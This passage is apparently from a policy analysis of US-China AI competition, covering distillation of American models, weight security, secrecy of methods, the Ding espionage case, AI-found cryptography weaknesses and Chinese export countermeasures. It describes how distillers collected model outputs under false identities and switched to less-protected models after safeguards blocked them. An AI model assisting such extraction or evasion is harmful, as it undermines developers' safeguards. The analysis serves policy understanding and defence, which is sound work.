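American companies defend their models in several ways, including by excluding customers based on ownership as well as location. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 12 November excludes any organisation headquartered in an unsupported region, or controlled or majority-owned by people there (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access*, 2026). Anthropic calls this a clarification of its existing rule. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required prior approval for outside services that give their users direct access to its models. Those services must also investigate suspected violations.

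Anthropic can require suspicious customers to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It also looks for patterns across accounts, because a request for help with data analysis is harmless on its own but not when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of near-copies. It tries to trace a group of accounts to one organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together.

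Anthropic and OpenAI have put most of their recent effort into protecting hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), from 12 October, reports early evidence that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. The company based this on the number of reasoning tokens they obtained, which it said was 10 to 100 times lower than before, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract its models' reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

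Those are large improvements, but the R1 experiment suggests that they may have to be this large to matter. A 90% cut would leave Alibaba with 30 billion tokens, still more than seven times as many as DeepSeek used. A 99% cut would leave it with 3 billion, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used. OpenAI's figure comes from its own tests, and people who want the reasoning will look for methods that those tests don't include. Protecting the reasoning also does little to stop a customer from using a model as a grader.

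Safeguards on one model have limited effect if developers can collect outputs from another good model that is less protected. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. New safeguards also don't stop a developer from using transcripts it has already collected to train its next model.

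The companies have also tightened their terms on outputs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) describes limits on training outside models with text from Claude or GPT that are narrower than a general ban. These terms will affect honest customers most, because developers using false identities were already breaking them. A European company that wants to train a small model on Claude's answers, for example, has to read the terms carefully.

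### What the government can do

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo that singled out China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns. He argued that these actors could release products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

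On 8 September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a stronger accusation in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Some details don't support so strong a claim. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither model existed until after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone build on it.

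They say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. This is possible, but Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release, so the data could have affected only the last stages of training. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case that involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is the one Z.ai abandoned.

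The agencies advise companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Altering responses makes stolen data less valuable without alerting the thief. But an honest customer whom a company suspects by mistake would also get worse answers, and would not know to complain.

Existing law gives American companies few ways to act against a developer in China. Their terms of service are contracts, which are hard to enforce there and bind only those who agreed to them. A company that bought transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have agreed to the terms. Copyright offers little help, because the US Copyright Office doesn't protect text without a human author. The government could add more developers to the Entity List, but Z.ai has been on it since January 2025.

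A bill against distillation would have to avoid outlawing an ordinary research method. SCSP distinguishes authorised from unauthorised distillation by whether a developer used deception or got around access controls to copy a competitor's model. That test is easier to write into law than a ban on a technique, because requests for programming help look much alike whatever their purpose. Congress could extend such a rule to companies that knowingly buy stolen transcripts, and punish them by restricting their access to American customers, cloud services or investors. Those penalties would matter more to Alibaba than to a startup with little business abroad.

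### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, similarly argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". If so, the problem is large, but American companies can fix much of it themselves because they can close accounts without help from foreign governments or customs officers.

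The speed of Chinese progress is some evidence that distillation helps. scaling01 found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since sometime between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation is one explanation, but scaling01 gives several others, including that it is easier to follow than to lead, that companies can train for the index's well-known tests, and that scaling01 picked the two fastest-growing Chinese developers for the comparison.

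One argument that distillation has only a modest effect is that a developer still has to pre-train a large model, build the software and run its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also points out that companies short of compute can get further by using it more efficiently, and DeepSeek has published many of its methods for doing so. The timing fits poorly with a large effect too, because China did most of its catching up before the campaigns that Anthropic has counted. SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index puts China's gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. However, the American agencies think that distillation had begun by late 2024.

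The companies that took the most output didn't do best, either. Between May and July 2026, Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, yet its Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3. This is good evidence that volume doesn't explain the gaps between Chinese developers, but weaker evidence that distillation doesn't matter, because the first few billion tokens may provide most of the benefit and every company in the table except Xiaomi probably had more than that.

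Some critics find the American complaint about distillation hypocritical. American developers trained their own models on books, websites and code without asking the authors, many of whom have sued. American companies also build on Chinese open-weight models and study Chinese papers. Covering Anthropic's first accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins". The comparison with Chinese models is weak, since DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation. Training on authors' work is a much closer parallel, because they, like the American developers, gave no permission. False identities and stolen payment cards still make the alleged campaigns worse than reading a public website. The charge of hypocrisy doesn't change how many months distillation saves a Chinese developer, but it makes it harder for American companies to win sympathy abroad.

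Neither SCSP nor EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) finds a published figure for how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A plausible rough guess is that distillation puts Chinese developers two or three months ahead of where they would otherwise be. China's shortage of compute should put them about nine months behind, but they have mostly been about two months closer than that, and the R1 experiment suggested a gain of about three months. However, the first estimate also includes what Chinese developers learn from published research, and the second comes from one small model.

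An effect of that size would make distillation much less than the core of Chinese AI, but still important for policy. Stopping it completely would set Chinese developers back almost as much as the 3.3 months from halving their compute. Chinese progress would also depend partly on American companies, because developers who train on the outputs of another company's models slow down when those models improve more slowly.

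A controlled experiment could replace guesses about how much a developer gains by training on an American model's outputs. The developer would post-train two copies of one pre-trained model with the same compute, using transcripts from an American model for only one copy. The difference between their scores on private tests, divided by the frontier's usual monthly progress, would give the effect in months. American companies could run this experiment on a published Chinese base model. Anthropic seems to have done something similar, since it reports "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. If it published the scores for different numbers of exchanges, outsiders could also see how much the gain shrinks when a developer gets 90% or 99% fewer exchanges.

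The new defences provide a second test of how much distillation matters. Most Chinese models released by early December must have used data from before October, so their successors will be the first to go without it. The November rule on rented chips will also slow these developers. Comparing progress in different subjects won't cleanly separate the two causes, because Anthropic found that distilled reasoning also improves a model at tasks the transcripts barely cover. Comparing companies would work best. If distillation matters a great deal, those that relied on it most should slow down more than others that lost a similar share of their chips.

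## Withholding models, guarding weights and keeping methods secret

Account bans protect only the models a company sells. An American developer can also keep its best model off the market for a while. A rival then has to steal the model's weights (its parameters) or work out how to build something similar.

### Limited release

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and some other organisations access so they could look for flaws in their own products first (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). Amazon's cloud offered the model only to organisations on an allow-list, with priority for companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).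 The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, 2026).

OpenAI took a milder approach in September, planning to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

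Both companies were worried about cyberattacks, but limiting a model's release also slows rivals. For 63 days, until Anthropic released the similarly capable Claude Fable 5, Chinese developers could not easily collect Mythos's answers, have it grade their own models or use it in their research. This delayed them by two months at most, and only in the part of their progress that depends on the outputs of American models, since they could still use older Claude models. Anthropic gave up revenue but little else, because its own staff had been using Mythos since February.

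Even a limited release tells competitors something useful. Anthropic published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and tests, and publicly disclosed that a general-purpose model could find flaws on this scale. A competitor that knows a result is possible can more confidently commit scarce chips to pursuing it.

Withheld models also distort outsiders' view of the gap. In July, scaling01 suspected that Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed close to the frontier mainly because American companies were holding back their best models, and thought nobody would talk of catching up if GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 were available. The prediction had mixed success, as GPT-6 Astra at first scored slightly below Moonshot's next model on the Artificial Analysis index, then well above it once the index changed. The choice of tests therefore seems to affect the apparent gap at least as much as withholding models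 does.

Developers don't always decide for themselves whether to withhold a model. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't say which models or how capable they were. Public rankings therefore probably understate what American companies have, though Chinese companies can hold models back too.

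### What a thief gets with the weights

A model withheld from outsiders can still be stolen, because its weights are files on a server. RAND (2024), an American research institute, calls the weights the "crown jewels" because they combine everything a developer has spent on data, methods and compute. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's internal structure, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

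Stealing a model's weights would cut the backward-looking lag to zero on the day of the theft. The lag would then grow again as the model's owner trained the next one. But the thief could use the stolen model to speed up research, and could read its hidden reasoning and the probability of every token, which the most complete form of distillation requires. Theft doesn't provide any chips, so a Chinese developer would still be able to serve far fewer users than the model's owner.

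Large weight files are easier to defend because they take longer to copy. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes. If its servers can send out only one megabyte a second, copying it takes more than 17 days, and security staff have that long to notice. RAND also recommends interfaces that let employees use the weights without being able to copy them.

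Careful network design doesn't help much if the developer hands out copies of its model. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta had given its first Llama model to researchers before it appeared online in March 2023, and a customer's employee leaked a Mistral model in January 2024. Anthropic's partners, by contrast, used Mythos as a service without receiving copies.

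RAND grades defences by the attacker they should stop. The table uses the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's later study of how to protect methods (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hacker making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
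| SL3 | Criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The most capable countries can carry out the operations in the SL4 row more than 100 times a year. A company at SL3 should therefore be safe from most criminals but not from a routine operation by a major intelligence service.

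Most frontier developers seem to be around that level or below it. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. Companies don't publish the details, so this was a personal guess. Anthropic says it has met its own "ASL-3" standard, which should protect its weights from most attackers. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest for when AI does nearly all of the company's AI research. According to ailabwatch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety plans, there is no good reason to find Google's plans credible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and probably still will when AI research becomes automated. These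 assessments may be out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI said in December 2026 that they had tightened security around their most capable models, without saying to what level.

No Chinese company's scores have jumped to the American level overnight, as they would have if it had started selling a stolen frontier model. But an intelligence agency could have stolen a model's weights and used them only for its own hacking without causing such a jump.

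### An export control that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, included the first American export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, even to its own servers there.

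The control would have done little to prevent theft directly, because thieves wouldn't apply for a licence. Its main effect would have been on where American companies could store and run their models, which matters because a copy in a poorly guarded foreign data centre is easier to steal.

The rule exempted published weights, since anyone can download them. RAND points out that securing individual copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, because there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is freely available. Each release of a stronger open-weight model would therefore have freed more closed models from control, including those of competitors that had published nothing.

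The government could have extended the control to open-weight models, but that would have meant requiring a license to publish them. It would also have left foreign developers to build on Chinese models, which now lead the open-weight category. Chinese developers already have Kimi K3, so an American company that publishes a weaker model gives them little new capability, though they may still learn something from its design.

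### How long a method stays secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare stolen weights with stolen methods. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but gets only that one model. A better training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. China has the engineers, but its shortage of chips makes it harder to test a stolen idea at full scale.

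The formula that relates compute to lag also shows what secrecy is worth. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the efficiency of methods threefold. A follower whose methods are m months older than the leader's falls behind by an extra

m × ln 3 / ln 12 ≈ 0.44 × m months.

Using methods that are six months old therefore adds 2.7 months to the follower's lag, slightly less than halving its compute would. Using methods that are a year old adds 5.3 months.

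American companies used to publish much of this knowledge. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. Meanwhile, American developers can combine DeepSeek's published ideas with their own secret ones.

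Some methods are much easier to hide than others. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the finished model, whereas outsiders can notice and reverse-engineer a reasoning model. Valuable ideas can also be simple enough to leak easily. Experts at their workshop thought that an overheard phone call could reveal the attention mechanism central to the transformer.

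OpenAI's o1 is the best-known test of whether secrecy slows competitors. When OpenAI previewed it on 12 September 2024, the company hid the model's reasoning and published no recipe. But it said that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, so competitors knew what to try. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks later and published the method behind R1 in January 2025. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, trained in a broadly similar way, the same week. That two labs released such models at once suggests rediscovery more than a single leak, although American officials think DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs.

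Secrecy had worked better before the release. Reuters reported on an early stage of OpenAI's project, then called Q*, in November 2023, but ten months later no competitor had a comparable product. Competitors evidently learned more from a working model than from the rumours. Withholding a model can therefore also protect the method behind it, at least while few outsiders can see what the model does.

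### What employees take with them

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people leaking methods. Employees can do this in conversation, at a conference, after moving to another company or in exchange for a bribe. The study's main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know a whole method. Stopping a capable state would take much more, including isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work.

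Keeping methods secret could slow a developer more than it helps. If secrecy cut its yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 2.5-fold, the developer would lose almost a month of progress every year. Those losses would add up, and within about three years they would cancel the one-time gain of 2.7 months from keeping its methods secret for six months. These figures are only illustrative.

The case of Linwei Ding shows how much one insider can take. Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs. He was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company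 and later founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The material described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a model's weights, but the material could be as useful as a training recipe to a country that struggles to get its own chips to work in large clusters.

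In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). The theft convictions stood, each with a maximum sentence of ten years (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)). That seems a weak deterrent for anyone who expects a Chinese company to pay well for similar files.

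### Researchers who never left China

Stolen files and returning engineers can't fully explain DeepSeek's work. The Hoover Institution (2026) found affiliations for 271 of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of those 271, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and another 80 had some American affiliation. American visa and employment rules would not have kept the 145 from learning their field, though many of them presumably learned from American papers.

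The figure is lower for the most important researchers. Of the 31 who appear on all seven papers, only ten have had purely Chinese careers. The researchers with American experience also have by far the most citations. Foreign training therefore seems more important to DeepSeek than the headline figure suggests, even if it was brief. The first version of Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

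The Hoover Institution also reports that 70.3% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China, and it concludes that the United States has trouble keeping the people it trains. The sample doesn't support that conclusion because it includes only people who wrote papers for DeepSeek, most of whom were bound to be in China. It leaves out Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or OpenAI. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American ones.

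This makes visas a poor tool for slowing China. Since 2020, the United States has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to China's military-civil fusion programme, and in September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. Restrictions keep out some people who would have taken their knowledge home. But if most of the best would have stayed, refusing them deprives American developers of researchers and may send some to Chinese competitors. Narrow screening for military ties makes more sense than broad restrictions.

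### The cryptography findings

In 2026, American developers had to decide how to handle discoveries that a rival could use directly. In July, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

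VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google later told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they might be able to with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods and exact timelines secret. The weaknesses don't affect the new American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

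The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued against slowing such work the day before. She supports careful disclosure but says nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field's growth.

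The companies' statement is good evidence for her view. Their researchers found weaknesses separately, in the same few months, using different models. If two developers can do that, a third probably can once its models are good enough. The two companies recruit from the same pool of people and have far more compute than any Chinese developer, so a Chinese discovery might take longer than the gap between models suggests, but Chinese researchers now know there is something to find.

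Secrecy can still give defenders time. The companies haven't said when they made their discoveries, but their private talks with the government began in the summer. If American models reached this ability in about August and Chinese models trail by the usual five to nine months, a Chinese developer could find the same weaknesses between January and May 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Even they have little time to spare, and many other organisations will need longer.

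Mathematics is also unusually hard to keep secret. A proof or an attack needs no factory, and anyone who finds one can check that it works. Someone who rediscovers a training method, however, has to test it on thousands of chips, so a chip shortage helps protect such methods even after the basic idea has leaked.

The NSA is now considering stricter secrecy, which may include requiring security clearances for AI researchers who work on cryptography and demanding the first look at new code-breaking discoveries, according to a Reuters report cited in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Experts told Reuters that foreign employees would probably have to stop working on this research, even if they had started it themselves. They would still know what they had found, and some might continue the work in a country that doesn't require an American clearance.

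## China's countermeasures

American export controls limit China's computing power, but China has several ways to hurt the United States in return. It can withhold minerals that American factories need, refuse to buy American chips, keep its best technology at home and give AI models away abroad. In 2025 it also got Washington to drop or soften some new restrictions, though the core chip controls of 2022 and 2023 remained in place.

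### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong at high temperatures, so makers of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need them. Chip factories also use rare earths, for example in the magnets that position wafers in lithography machines. Gallium goes into chips for radar and power supplies, and germanium into infrared lenses and optical fibre. An AI processor contains very little of any of these, so an embargo would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers long before it stopped a data centre.

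China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also produces about 98% of new gallium and roughly 60% of germanium. Refining rare earths is harder to replace than mining them, because separating them takes hundreds of repeated chemical steps and leaves toxic waste. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining and germanium mostly of zinc refining, so a country can't start producing gallium by opening a mine for it.

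China controls these exports through licences. The exporter applies to the commerce ministry, and customs officers hold the goods until they have checked the licence, according to Zhongshen, a guide for exporters. The ministry has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide. By working slowly or asking for more documents, it can therefore reduce supply without announcing anything. Beijing also learns from the applications which foreign companies need which metals.

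In October 2025 China copied two of the most powerful American methods. On 29 September BIS had extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its lists, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths. The new controls included an ownership test and, for the first time, covered some goods made abroad, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). A Japanese company could have needed Beijing's permission to export a magnet containing a little Chinese dysprosium. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman presented the controls as partly a response to the BIS rule. But rules this detailed probably took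 longer than ten days to write, so Beijing may have had them ready and waited for an occasion to announce them.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of that month and extended it in September 2026. It left the Chinese controls in this position in early December:

| Chinese control | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (August 2023) | In force |
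| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium (April 2025) | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and some foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

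The truce left Beijing free to keep rationing the most important magnet metals. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

Traders evade Chinese controls in much the same way as American ones. In July 2025 Reuters found that large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico despite China's ban. Shortages also help China's competitors. That month the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep most of its leverage until late in the decade.

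### Which American rules did the bargaining change?

Washington relaxed or delayed several chip measures while it was negotiating over minerals. That doesn't prove that the minerals were the reason.

| Date | What Washington did | Was Chinese pressure the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Allowed sales of chip-design software again | Very probably |
| July 2025 | Promised licences for Nvidia's H20 | Partly |
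| November 2025 | Suspended the 50% ownership rule for a year | Almost certainly |
| December 2025 | Announced sales of the H200 | Possibly, but other causes fit better |
| June 2026 | Put off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List | Unclear |

In the clearest case, Washington stopped software sales to China in May 2025 after complaining that China was issuing rare-earth licences too slowly. It allowed the sales again a few weeks after negotiators met in London. Washington also suspended the ownership rule after only six weeks, in exchange for China suspending its October controls. This let unlisted subsidiaries of Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC keep buying equipment. In both cases, however, China only regained the access it had a few months earlier.

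The H20 decision had more than one cause. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had put the chip in "the trade deal with the magnets", but Jensen Huang and David Sacks had also been arguing for the sales. Lobbying and the promised 25% fee explain the H200 decision better than Chinese pressure does. Beijing kept most of those chips out, so it probably had not bargained hard for them.

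A weekly trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government mentions the June 2026 delay. The delay may have been a concession, but officials also postpone listings for ordinary reasons. Bargaining probably prevented other rules from being issued. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department had been told to avoid tough new controls on China during the talks.

AsiaOne quotes the China director of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who counts "the easing of the technology embargo" among Beijing's gains from dealing with Trump. That fits 2025 better than 2026, because during the truce Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in May and on rented data centres in November. China seems to have enough leverage to get new measures reversed when it retaliates at once, but it hasn't stopped Washington from adding more.

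### Refusing Nvidia's chips

Beijing has also turned down chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised H20 licences, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. The complaint had some basis, since members of Congress were already proposing to make AI chips report their location. But security doesn't seem to have been the only motive. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer but weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

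Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had also been told not to let in Nvidia's H200, and Beijing began to admit limited numbers only in the summer. By approving purchases case by case, Beijing can give its best developers some good chips without letting Nvidia take the whole market back from Huawei.

China delays its own models by refusing American chips. If the 879,000 chips that BIS approved by May were mostly H200s and all of them had entered China, the country would have about a fifth more compute. Because effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that would shorten China's lag by a little under a month. Beijing gets little in return for refusing the chips until Huawei can make enough to replace them.

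The government supports domestic chips in other ways too. In November 2025, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

Cheap electricity is a fairly weak incentive to buy Chinese chips. At Huawei's Horinger site, hardware with the capacity of one H100 needs about 2.1 kilowatts, or 18,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed six cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,100, so halving the price saves about $550 a year on equipment that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The discount offsets some of the inefficiency of Chinese chips, but the restrictions on buying American ones probably bring Huawei far more customers.

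### Keeping technology at home

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. It had added recommendation algorithms in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok, and methods for extracting gallium in 2025.

The draft would ban some AI exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data; high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work; and methods for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. Other AI technologies on the list would need a licence. The table gives the main conditions described in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article from the magazine 南风窗.

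| Area | What would need a licence |
|---|---|
| Models | Core technology of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, with at least 2 trillion parameters, or among the world's ten most capable |
| Agents | Reliable planning over 20 or more steps, coordination of 60 or more agents, or accurate use of 200 or more outside tools |
| Chips | Design technology for advanced processors and memory, including processors at 14 nanometres or below |
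| Computing clusters | Technology for linking and running 10,000 or more AI chips |

Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese companies could still sell finished chips abroad. They would need a licence mainly to install an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers or to sell the rights to their technology.

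The operations threshold matches the one in the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and China also exempts technology that is already public. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit but exempt because its weights are published. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the limit, but it is closed, so it would need a licence. Chinese models could avoid the top-ten condition by falling behind their competitors, and in early December none of them was in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index.

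荣's section on clusters is the most informative about which Chinese methods might now be worth protecting. It lists ways to keep a training run going when chips fail, schedule traffic between chips and combine different kinds of chip. A country with too few good chips has to become skilled at all three. These methods would be more useful to a Gulf or Southeast Asian buyer with mixed hardware than to an American company with a large supply of identical Nvidia chips.

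The list includes 14-nanometre chips, which are several generations old, so a technology's inclusion doesn't prove that China leads in it. The commerce ministry also gives safety reasons for the controls, including the danger that AI could write malicious software. 荣 points out that a list of controlled technologies also gives negotiators something to trade. Consultation closed on 15 November. The gallium change took a little over six months from draft to final rule, so a similar schedule would put the AI controls in force around the end of April 2027. Until the controls take effect, exporters have to register certain transfers.

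China has already blocked the sale of an AI startup to an American company. Manus, which developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus said it was independent again. The decision will discourage other founders from moving abroad just before a sale, but it could also persuade some to leave China before they have built anything.

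China also tries to keep researchers from taking knowledge abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain an executive to gain leverage. Two weeks later, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits reduce leaks but also cut researchers off from conversations that have helped China catch up.

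### Giving models away

While China guards unpublished technology, most of its leading developers publish their model weights. The shortage of chips makes this sensible. When a Brazilian company runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, Moonshot needs no chips to serve it. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, notes that open weights move the computing cost to the countries that use the models. American controls can therefore limit how many people Chinese companies serve from their own data centres without limiting how many use Chinese models.

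Users still need powerful hardware to run the model. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. A server like this costs around $400,000, so Moonshot is mainly giving its model to companies, universities and governments.

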